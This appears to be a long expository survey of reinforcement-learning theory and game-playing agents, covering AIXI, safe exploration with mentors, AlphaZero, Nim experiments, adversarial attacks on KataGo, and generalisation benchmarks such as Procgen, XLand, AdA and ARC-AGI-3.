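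Leike and Hutter call the universal computers behind their bad priors unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Requiring that each of two computers can imitate the other with a short program need not exclude them. For ε = 0.1, imitation in one direction takes only about four bits. The other direction takes little more than descriptions of the original computer and of the policy π, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. The theorem does not imply that a sensible prior would fail like this, but it shows that a prior can include every computable environment and still fail.

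Leike and Hutter's other main result is that every policy is Pareto optimal, provided the class of environments includes all those in AIXI's mixture. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had already proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. To see why every policy is, suppose another policy does better than a policy π in some environment. At some point in that environment, the two must choose different actions. Another computable environment leads to the same point, then gives reward for ever to agents that choose as π does and nothing to the rest. The other policy does worse than π there, so it fails to do at least as well in every environment. As with averaging over all problems, the class is so broad that it includes environments suited to every policy.

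*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration, for instance through Thompson sampling, can help with AIXI's failures. An agent using this method picks an environment at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs. It acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then picks again. Leike and co-authors prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that this method achieves weak optimality.

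### The danger of trying everything

More exploration also brings more danger. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Their theorem assumes the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum of 1.

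Suppose the agent has tried a course of action a hundred times without success. In some computable environment, the hundred-and-first attempt leads to the maximum reward for ever, and until then that environment looks exactly like the real one. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same holds after every later failure. It must therefore keep trying every computable course of action for ever, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

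If one of these actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about one in 23,000, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer harm itself would have lost most of its other abilities too. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker version of the result, which requires the opportunities to recur with a frequency that does not shrink to zero.

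One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could not be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. AIXI does not keep exploring, which looks sensible by comparison.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction will take. It also applies only to agents that must allow for every computable environment. An agent that already knows falls are deadly doesn't have to test them, but it loses the guarantee for environments where jumping would be rewarded.

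### Recovery and teachers

Researchers usually avoid these results by considering only environments that permit recovery. They often assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes the two doors. It also allows a stricter standard, regret, which is the difference between the most reward an agent could have expected by acting optimally from the start and the reward it has collected. Leike and co-authors prove that if the environment permits recovery and the discounting meets certain conditions, the average regret per step under Thompson sampling approaches zero.

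A smaller class can also make the agent computable. If a program can list all the environments in the class, Lattimore and Hutter's agent needs only a source of random numbers. But assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes does not make learning fast, because the thirty-step lock also permits recovery. Cohen and colleagues object to this assumption mainly because some mistakes in the real world are permanent. An algorithm that ignores the possibility of disaster may cause one, which is much worse than the slight loss in performance that often results from wrongly assuming a particular kind of measurement noise.

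Another reply is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best to it. They prove that in any computable environment, Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The proof requires that Mentee's horizon stays bounded and that it assigns some probability to the mentor's actual policy from the start.

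Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave an agent that entered it a reward of −30 at every later step. Some squares often gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor. It also did better than Inq, Thompson sampling and one other asymptotically optimal agent, all of which fell into traps while exploring. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its steps.

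The experiment is small, and the guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs. A careless mentor could also lead it into one. But the approach resembles how people learn. Parents make a child's surroundings safe enough that the child can recover from most mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time children explore alone, they should know which experiments to avoid.

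### The big world hypothesis

AIXI considers every computable world, but none of those worlds could contain AIXI, because it is not itself computable. A real agent is part of a world much larger than itself. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent cannot store the best action for every situation, so it has to approximate.

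They also conclude that the agent should never stop learning. Suppose a building has a million rooms, each with a good door and a bad one, and an agent can remember the good door for a thousand of them. If it fills its memory once and then stops learning, it knows the good door in 0.1% of the rooms. If it keeps replacing old entries with entries for nearby rooms, it can know nearly every door it is about to use, provided it stays in one area for a while and mistakes aren't permanent. Even though the building never changes, the rooms most useful to remember change as the agent moves.

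In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed and Sutton say that the world is far more complex than any simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Even a very large agent can face this problem. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, note that earlier work imposed explicit limits on the agent, and that such limits can be arbitrary. In the setting they describe, the agent is part of its environment, which constrains it whatever its capacity, and making the agent larger also makes its world larger.

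An agent may have little to relearn even when the difference in size is large. If the good door is on the left in even-numbered rooms and on the right in odd-numbered ones, a rule of a few bytes covers the whole building. The argument is strongest when the world is too irregular for such rules. Even then, an agent can adapt without changing its weights, as the networks that learn in context do, provided the information it needs fits in its working memory.

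## One training method applied to many games

An agent that plays board games or video games avoids many of the difficulties of acting in every computable environment. A mistake has no effect after the game ends, the rules stay fixed, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Researchers have developed training methods that work on many such games with few or no changes, although each game still gets its own network, trained from random weights.

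### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues presented in 2017, starts with only the rules and learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play).

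AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Training repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs hundreds of simulations. Each one follows a line of moves to a position that it has not examined yet, and the network estimates that position's value.
2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations visited most, and continues in this way until the game ends.
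3. For every position in the game, it stores the share of visits π(a) that each move a received, and the final result z for the player to move.
4. Gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities p(a) closer to the visit shares, and its value v closer to the result, by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone because it combines many evaluations and sometimes reaches the end of the game. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the search better.

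Older chess programs looked at every move to some depth, because a harmless-looking move can hide a deep attack. Plaat points out that the kind of search AlphaZero uses deliberately skips moves. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability from the network, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant.

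Suppose that c is 1.5 and that a move with P = 0.6 and an average value of 0.5 has received all the simulations so far. An untried move counts as an even game, with Q = 0. The search first tries it after about 70 simulations if the network gives it a probability of 5%, after about 1,200 at 1%, and after about 11 million at 0.01%. The search can therefore correct small errors in the network's probabilities but may never correct large ones. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities of the next move so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves too.

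AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. It also beat the strongest programs in shogi and Go. Training took nine hours for chess, twelve hours for shogi and thirteen days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's TPU processors generating the games.

### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third gives the move probabilities and the value for any hidden state. The search works as in AlphaZero, but with hidden states instead of positions.

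Training compares only the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with their targets. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the picture from its hidden state, so it can ignore a moving background that has no effect on the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for the typical score on 57 Atari games. It searches without using the rules, but it doesn't learn entirely without them. In every training game, another program enforces the rules and gives MuZero the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

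### Atari games and 150 other tasks

A system can have a high typical score and still fail completely at some games. MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. As with the thirty-step lock, random play almost never reaches the first reward.

Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. Its training adds an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also trains a range of policies, from ones that mostly explore to ones that mostly collect points, and learns which to use at each stage of training. On the last game, Skiing, it needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score. That is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second, whereas the human tester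 had practised for about two hours.

DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2023), also learns a model of its environment, but doesn't use it for search. Instead, it trains its policy on imagined sequences of events that the model generates. To handle very different scales of reward, DreamerV3 predicts sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1) instead of x itself. This turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 10,000 into 9.2, so the same settings can work for both.

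DreamerV3 used a single configuration to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and Minecraft. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that it learned a separate model and policy for each task. The results are strong evidence that one method can work on many tasks, but people had already put these tasks into a suitable form.

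For each task, people supplied a program that runs the environment, a format for observations and actions, a reward and a great deal of computing power. DreamerV3, for example, was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, but its designers rewarded it for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond and made blocks break faster than in the normal game. If they had rewarded only the diamond, the task would have been much more like the thirty-step lock.

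### Nim

Nim is a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns choosing a heap and removing one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and check whether each column has an odd or even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
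| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd or even | even | odd | even |

This column-by-column parity is called the exclusive-or, or nim-sum. If every column is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play, because any move changes one heap and makes at least one column odd. If any column is odd, the player to move can always make them all even. Here, that means taking two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. No other move wins, because making every column even by changing another heap would require adding counters to it.

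Someone with pencil and paper can apply this rule to fifty heaps in a few minutes. The mathematician Harvey Friedman proposed Nim as a challenge for AI in 2017. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps, then compared its network with the known solution. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13.

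| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions the network judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The network's choice of moves also got worse as the number of heaps grew, from much better than random with five heaps to hardly better than random with seven.

A program that always answered "winning" would also be right 90% of the time with five heaps. Whatever the first four heaps contain, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes every column even, so 90% of all positions are winning. With seven heaps, the same program would be right about 94% of the time on evenly sampled positions, so a network that scored about 50% had not learned even that most positions are winning, which doesn't require computing parity.

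A likely reason for the low score is how self-play labels positions. When two weak players meet, all the winner's positions are labelled won and all the loser's lost, so about half the positions get each label, whatever their true value. Zhou and Riis also consider such wrong labels a serious obstacle. So the low score alone doesn't show that parity was the problem.

Individual positions show how the search fails. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight, which loses. According to the visit shares that Zhou and Riis report, the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. In a position with six heaps, the network's probabilities were also wrong but less extreme, and the search had found the winning move by 65,536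 simulations.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. On a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, a program can become a champion by memorising to start by removing the whole heap of two. To be an expert, it also has to work out whether the number of single counters is odd or even at any later stage. In the experiments, newly trained versions kept beating older ones for a while, even though their networks evaluated most positions poorly.

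Two control experiments on the five-heap board tested whether parity was the cause. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that store each position separately. The tables found the best move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network, so self-play and search had produced enough good examples. In the other, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter every turn, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

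The lookup table is the better evidence because it leaves the game unchanged. The other control removes parity, but it also makes the rest of the game much easier, since the same kind of move is always best.

### Whether more computing power or another network would help

These experiments were small, which limits what can be concluded from them. The network had a single recurrent layer with 128 units, and the search used at most 100 simulations per move in training, compared with 800 for AlphaZero. Running millions of simulations with the finished network doesn't show what longer training would achieve. A network could memorise all 645,120 positions of the seven-heap game. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not test every design, and say that they wanted to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim. A revised version of their paper has since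 appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* (Queen Mary University of London, *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws*, 2026).

With fifty heaps, a network cannot memorise every position. In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) proves that no network of moderate size, fixed depth and fixed precision can play perfectly on large boards if it sees only the current position. The proof uses a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one or none. The winning move reduces the heap of two to one counter if the number of single counters is odd, and removes the heap if it is even. Always finding this move therefore requires computing parity, which networks of this kind cannot do.

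But this theorem cannot explain the failures in the experiments, because the recurrent network read the board one symbol at a time, so its number of steps grew with the size of the board. It could in principle have kept track of the nim-sum as it read. The difficulty was finding suitable weights, as it is when gradient descent is used to learn secret parities.

Riis also shows that knowing the previous position can make the problem much easier. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, where every binary column is even, and the opponent reduces the 5 (101) to 3 (011). This changes the fours and twos columns. The player can make every column even again by changing the same two columns, reducing the 4 (100) to 2 (010) and leaving 1, 2 and 3. The reply depends only on the heap that has just changed and one other heap, so the player doesn't have to add up the whole board.

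In an experiment with twenty heaps, Riis trained networks on a million examples of correct replies. A network given only the current position stayed near chance, while one also given the previous position became almost perfect. AlphaZero receives several past positions in chess and Go, but Zhou and Riis left them out for Nim because the current heaps contain all the information a player needs.

The objection is therefore partly right, since a different input makes good play much easier to learn. But the trick works only if every column was even before the opponent's move, so it doesn't help a player recover from a mistake. Riis also supplied the correct replies and does not claim that self-play would discover them. He knew the solution to Nim when he chose the input, whereas AlphaZero was attractive because it did not need such knowledge. No experiment has yet shown whether far more self-play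 would be enough without that knowledge.

### Strong Go programs that lose to weak players

Programs that play better than any human have similar gaps. Zhou and Riis describe a position in which Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. In Go, researchers have found a way to exploit such gaps in almost every game.

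Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program that also learned by self-play. KataGo's weights stayed fixed during this training. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

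The opponent does not play Go well in general. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes positions that beat strong programs but would lose to relative newcomers to the game. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

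Self-play gives little protection against this kind of attack because both players have the same blind spot. If neither tries to capture a ring, the games contain no examples that would correct the network's evaluation of it.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Gleave and Pelrine, tested three repairs. For each one they trained a new opponent to look for remaining weaknesses:

| Repair | Games won by the new opponent |
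|---|---|
| Adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

KataGo's developers had made the first of these fixes themselves. Training on known attacks helped against those attacks, but none of the three programs could withstand a new opponent trained to beat it.

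KataGo keeps losing to the same trick because its weights do not change between games. A human champion who lost a few games that way would start to look out for rings. The test is arguably unfair, since an opponent that could play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a human champion could plausibly find weaknesses too. Such programs still beat every human in ordinary play, but the losses are evidence that a program can do so without being an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense.

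### Silver's case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks learning from experience can go much further than games. He and Richard Sutton argued in the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions and less from human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He wants to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

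His new company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, is meant to do this with reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe so far. Six people joined as "cofounders" in September 2026, including Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the learned training rule Disco57 at DeepMind and will run reinforcement learning at the company. The funding and the hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the plan seriously, but the technical case still depends on earlier results, mainly from games.

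Go supports his argument. A version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, so human examples were not necessary and may have held the older program back. Self-play also provides an unlimited supply of games against an opponent that improves along with the learner.

But unlimited experience helps only if it includes what the learner still needs to learn. The Nim program could generate any number of games, but most of its labels were unreliable. KataGo played many millions of games without learning to defend its rings of stones. More varied opponents could fix some of this, as could a system that keeps learning after its first defeats, which Silver and Sutton propose. The repairs to KataGo suggest that this would take more than a few rounds of extra training.

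Outside games, there is usually no program that returns the result of an action within a fraction of a second. Silver and Sutton suggest taking rewards from measurements in the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a language tutor. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. If a health assistant had to wait one day for the result of each piece of advice, the same number of trials would take about 120,000 years with one user, or 44 days with a million.

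Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn models of the world, so that the agents can practise in simulation as DreamerV3 does. This reduces the number of real trials, but Luo and colleagues note that a policy can learn to exploit errors in a learned simulator. A health assistant might find advice that works only in the simulator, and only real trials would reveal the mistake.

Learning without end is also a weaker goal than discovering the foundations of all knowledge. A program that each year mastered Nim with one more heap would never stop learning, but it would always play badly on some larger boards.

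## One trained agent in levels and games it has not seen

AlphaZero's successes show how well a training method works. To test a trained agent, researchers change the task and keep the agent's weights fixed. The change can be small, such as a new level of the same game, or large, such as a game whose rules and goal the agent has to discover. Zero-shot generalisation is how well the agent performs on the new task without practice. In-context adaptation is when the agent gets several attempts and improves by remembering the earlier ones.

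### New levels of a known game

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that generates a different level from each starting number. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, one on an almost unlimited supply of levels and the others on sets of 100 to 16,000. Then they tested all the agents on levels none of them had played.

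| Levels in training | Training levels completed, deeper network | New levels completed, deeper network | New levels completed, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% | 90% |

With 100 training levels, the agents completed almost every level they had practised but only two thirds of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's generalisation gap, the difference between these two success rates, had shrunk from 33 percentage points to less than two. The simpler network never completed more than about 90% of new levels, but with 16,000 training levels it completed only 89% of its training levels too, so by then it was limited mainly by how well it could play the game rather than by how well it generalised.

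Several standard remedies for memorisation narrowed the gap when the agents trained on 500 levels. The most effective was to add randomness during training, for example by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one.

Mazes required far more training examples. The agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and had 500 steps to find the goal. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap fell below one percentage point only at 64,000 mazes. Following the wall on one side would eventually solve every one of these mazes, yet the agents needed tens of thousands of examples to become reliable. They may have learned something faster than wall-following, which can exceed the 500-step limit in the largest mazes.

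*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen. A separate agent is trained on each game, and a program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think that in a large set, easy levels teach skills that help with difficult ones.

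One of their experiments casts doubt on older results from Atari games. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which completing a level led to the next and any failure ended the attempt. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Standard Atari training resembles the fixed sequence because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations, so a record Atari score may reflect a memorised route.

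Even a perfect result on CoinRun or Procgen would show only modest generalisation, because the new levels have the same controls, rules, goal and generating program as the training levels. In the sorting example, the equivalent is testing a network on new lists of the same length.

### What the agent doesn't know about a new level

Part of the gap has a cause that ordinary supervised learning lacks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But in a new zoo, it would do better to look through the windows if it misreads more than 5%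 of new maps.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is technically fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one, so in practice the otters' location is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. It is as if somebody had listed all the environments that fit the training data, drawn one in secret, and put the agent in it. If the agent's initial beliefs are well chosen, its expected score on this hidden draw equals its expected score on new levels.

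One experiment tested the idea with pictures of clothing. An agent has to name the item in a picture and keeps guessing until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to stick to one answer for each picture. This works perfectly on the training pictures, where its first answer is always right, but on a new picture it can repeat the same wrong answer until the episode ends.

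Suppose the agent's evidence makes a new picture a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with 0.3 and a dress with 0.1. An agent without memory that guesses label i with probability qᵢ needs 1/qᵢ guesses on average if i is correct. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

Σᵢ pᵢ/qᵢ − 1,

where pᵢ is the probability that label i is correct. The strategies then compare as follows:

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
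|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt", for up to 20 guesses | 8 |
| Guess each label with its probability pᵢ | 2 |
| Guess each label in proportion to √pᵢ | 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

The square-root strategy is the best one for an agent without memory. An agent that remembers its failed guesses can do better by ruling them out. All four strategies would do equally well on training pictures whose labels the agent already knows.

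This helps explain why random actions improved the CoinRun agents, since some randomness can stop an agent from repeating the same mistake. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same randomness everywhere can also fail badly. The right amount depends on how unsure the agent is, so it should act decisively in a maze much like those from training but may do better to wander in an unfamiliar one.

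Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying from a combined policy. For every action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these values to sum to one. Where the four prefer different actions, the combined policy keeps some probability on each. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat a standard method on new levels of three Procgen games and equalled it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, training left the standard agent worse on new mazes than it had been with random weights, while LEEP avoided this decline.

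LEEP narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and its four policies cover only a small part of the uncertainty. The policies also have no memory, so they can't work by elimination as the best clothing guesser does, though an agent that remembers its attempts could.

### New tasks in a known world

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind built to vary the goal as well as the layout. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), each task consists of a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. A goal combines simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not", such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Players receive a reward of 1 at each step when their goal is met. The controls, first-person view, physics and set of building blocks stay the same in every task.

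The agent trained on 700,000 games. A program continually adjusted the training tasks to match the agents' progress, because a fixed mix didn't work well enough. Stooke and colleagues held out whole games from training, including Capture the Flag, hide and seek, and tag. The agent played these reasonably well with no practice, and it got some reward in every evaluation level that people could solve.

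"Some reward" is a low bar, because an agent gets it by meeting the goal for just one of the 900 steps. Capture the Flag was also partly familiar to the agent. The red player's goal was to have a purple cube and a black cube on its own floor, and the agent had practised with such cubes, floors and opponents in other combinations. It also received a description of its goal. It still had to combine familiar skills to meet a new goal, which is much more than CoinRun demands.

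Another 100 million steps of training on a new task, which took about half an hour on DeepMind's computers, could greatly raise the agent's score. Agents that started from random weights often learned nothing in that time. Experience in XLand therefore made later learning faster, though this extra training changes the agent's weights.

### An agent that learns between attempts

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, adapts without changing its weights. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules to XLand that let objects change each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. Some or all of these rules can be hidden, so the player has to find them by experiment.

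In training, AdA faced each task between one and six times in a row, with each attempt lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world was reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory. Training changed the weights to increase the reward over the whole series of attempts. An agent does well on this measure if it uses an early attempt to find out which objects combine and a later one to apply what it found. As in the image experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, the network developed this procedure without being programmed to, because it increased the reward.

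The network is a transformer that takes its earlier observations, actions and rewards as input. It could use about 1,800 time steps of this history, or four minutes of play, enough for six of the longest attempts. A recurrent network without attention adapted far worse. Choosing tasks at random also worked poorly, because most were too easy or too hard. The best selection method kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room for improvement in its final attempt.

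The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator and 30 single-player tasks designed by hand. On more than 80% of the generated tasks, AdA scored higher with more attempts. Most of the gain came with the second attempt, but scores kept rising up to 13 attempts, more than it had in training. In a task where some pairs of objects lead to a dead end, it tried combinations in the early attempts, then repeated the successful one more quickly. After eight attempts, AdA did nearly as well as an agent whose weights had been adjusted to the test tasks.

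Human players attempted the same 30 hand-made tasks as AdA, and their scores improved at about the same rate. The claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale is based on this result. The players complained of lag in the game, so the comparison of rates is more reliable than the comparison of scores.

AdA could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA had learned a way of experimenting that suited its training tasks, and its memory could not produce a kind of behaviour that training had hardly ever rewarded.

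AdA's speed also depends on whether its training is counted. It needed only a few minutes for a new task because it had already trained for 100 billion steps. If each step is one of its decisions, of which it makes seven or eight a second, that is more than 400 years of play. This is hard to compare with human learning, because people bring decades of experience to a new game, as well as abilities shaped by evolution.

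AdA did better on new tasks when its training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion rather than 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. Larger networks and longer memories also improved scores, especially after several attempts and on the tasks where AdA did worst. As in CoinRun, where more training levels closed the gap between scores on training levels and new ones, training on a wider set of tasks widened the set on which the agent could succeed.

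### Commercial games

A different game can change what the buttons do, what the objects look like and what counts as winning. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish between succeeding on new levels and transferring a trained policy from one game to another.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) is a single network trained on hundreds of tasks. With the same weights, it played Atari games, described pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating records of specialised agents, so its results show that one network can store many skills, but show much less about whether it can handle new ones. Gato needed further training on demonstrations to perform tasks held out of its original training, and on one of these, the Atari game Boxing, the original training gave it no clear advantage.

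Three later systems use interfaces that many games share:

- Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) builds on the language model Gemini, watches the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its held-out games included the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, where it followed instructions more successfully than the first SIMA.
- ByteDance's Game-TARS (2025) also uses keyboard and mouse actions. Its developers tested it on unseen three-dimensional browser games and reported results close to those of people new to the games.
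- NVIDIA's NitroGen (2026) learned to imitate players from videos that show their controller inputs. After further training on a game held out of the videos, it did better than a network that started that game from scratch.

These tests go further than XLand because independent studios made the games, with no common set of building blocks. The games still have a lot in common with the training material, because commercial designers follow conventions so that customers can start playing quickly. For example, the same stick or key moves the character in many games.

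"Unseen" also means different things here. NitroGen's result measures how much earlier games help with learning a new one, whereas SIMA 2 had to act without training on the held-out game. But a language model such as Gemini was almost certainly trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so it can have learned that wood makes a crafting table before it takes a step in the game. That ability is useful, and people often approach a new game the same way, but it makes a popular game a poor test of whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules.

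### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, designed a set of games to remove such help. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a square. No text explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers also excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

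To keep the games distinct, the designers used a test similar to comparing program lengths. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also had programs press buttons at random, up to a million times, to make sure that luck alone would rarely get a player past the introductory level.

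There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 that the foundation guards more closely for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work by different rules. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was accepted only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard and does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

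A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs. Let a be the player's number of actions and h the median number among the people who completed the level. The score is

[min(1.15, h/a)]².

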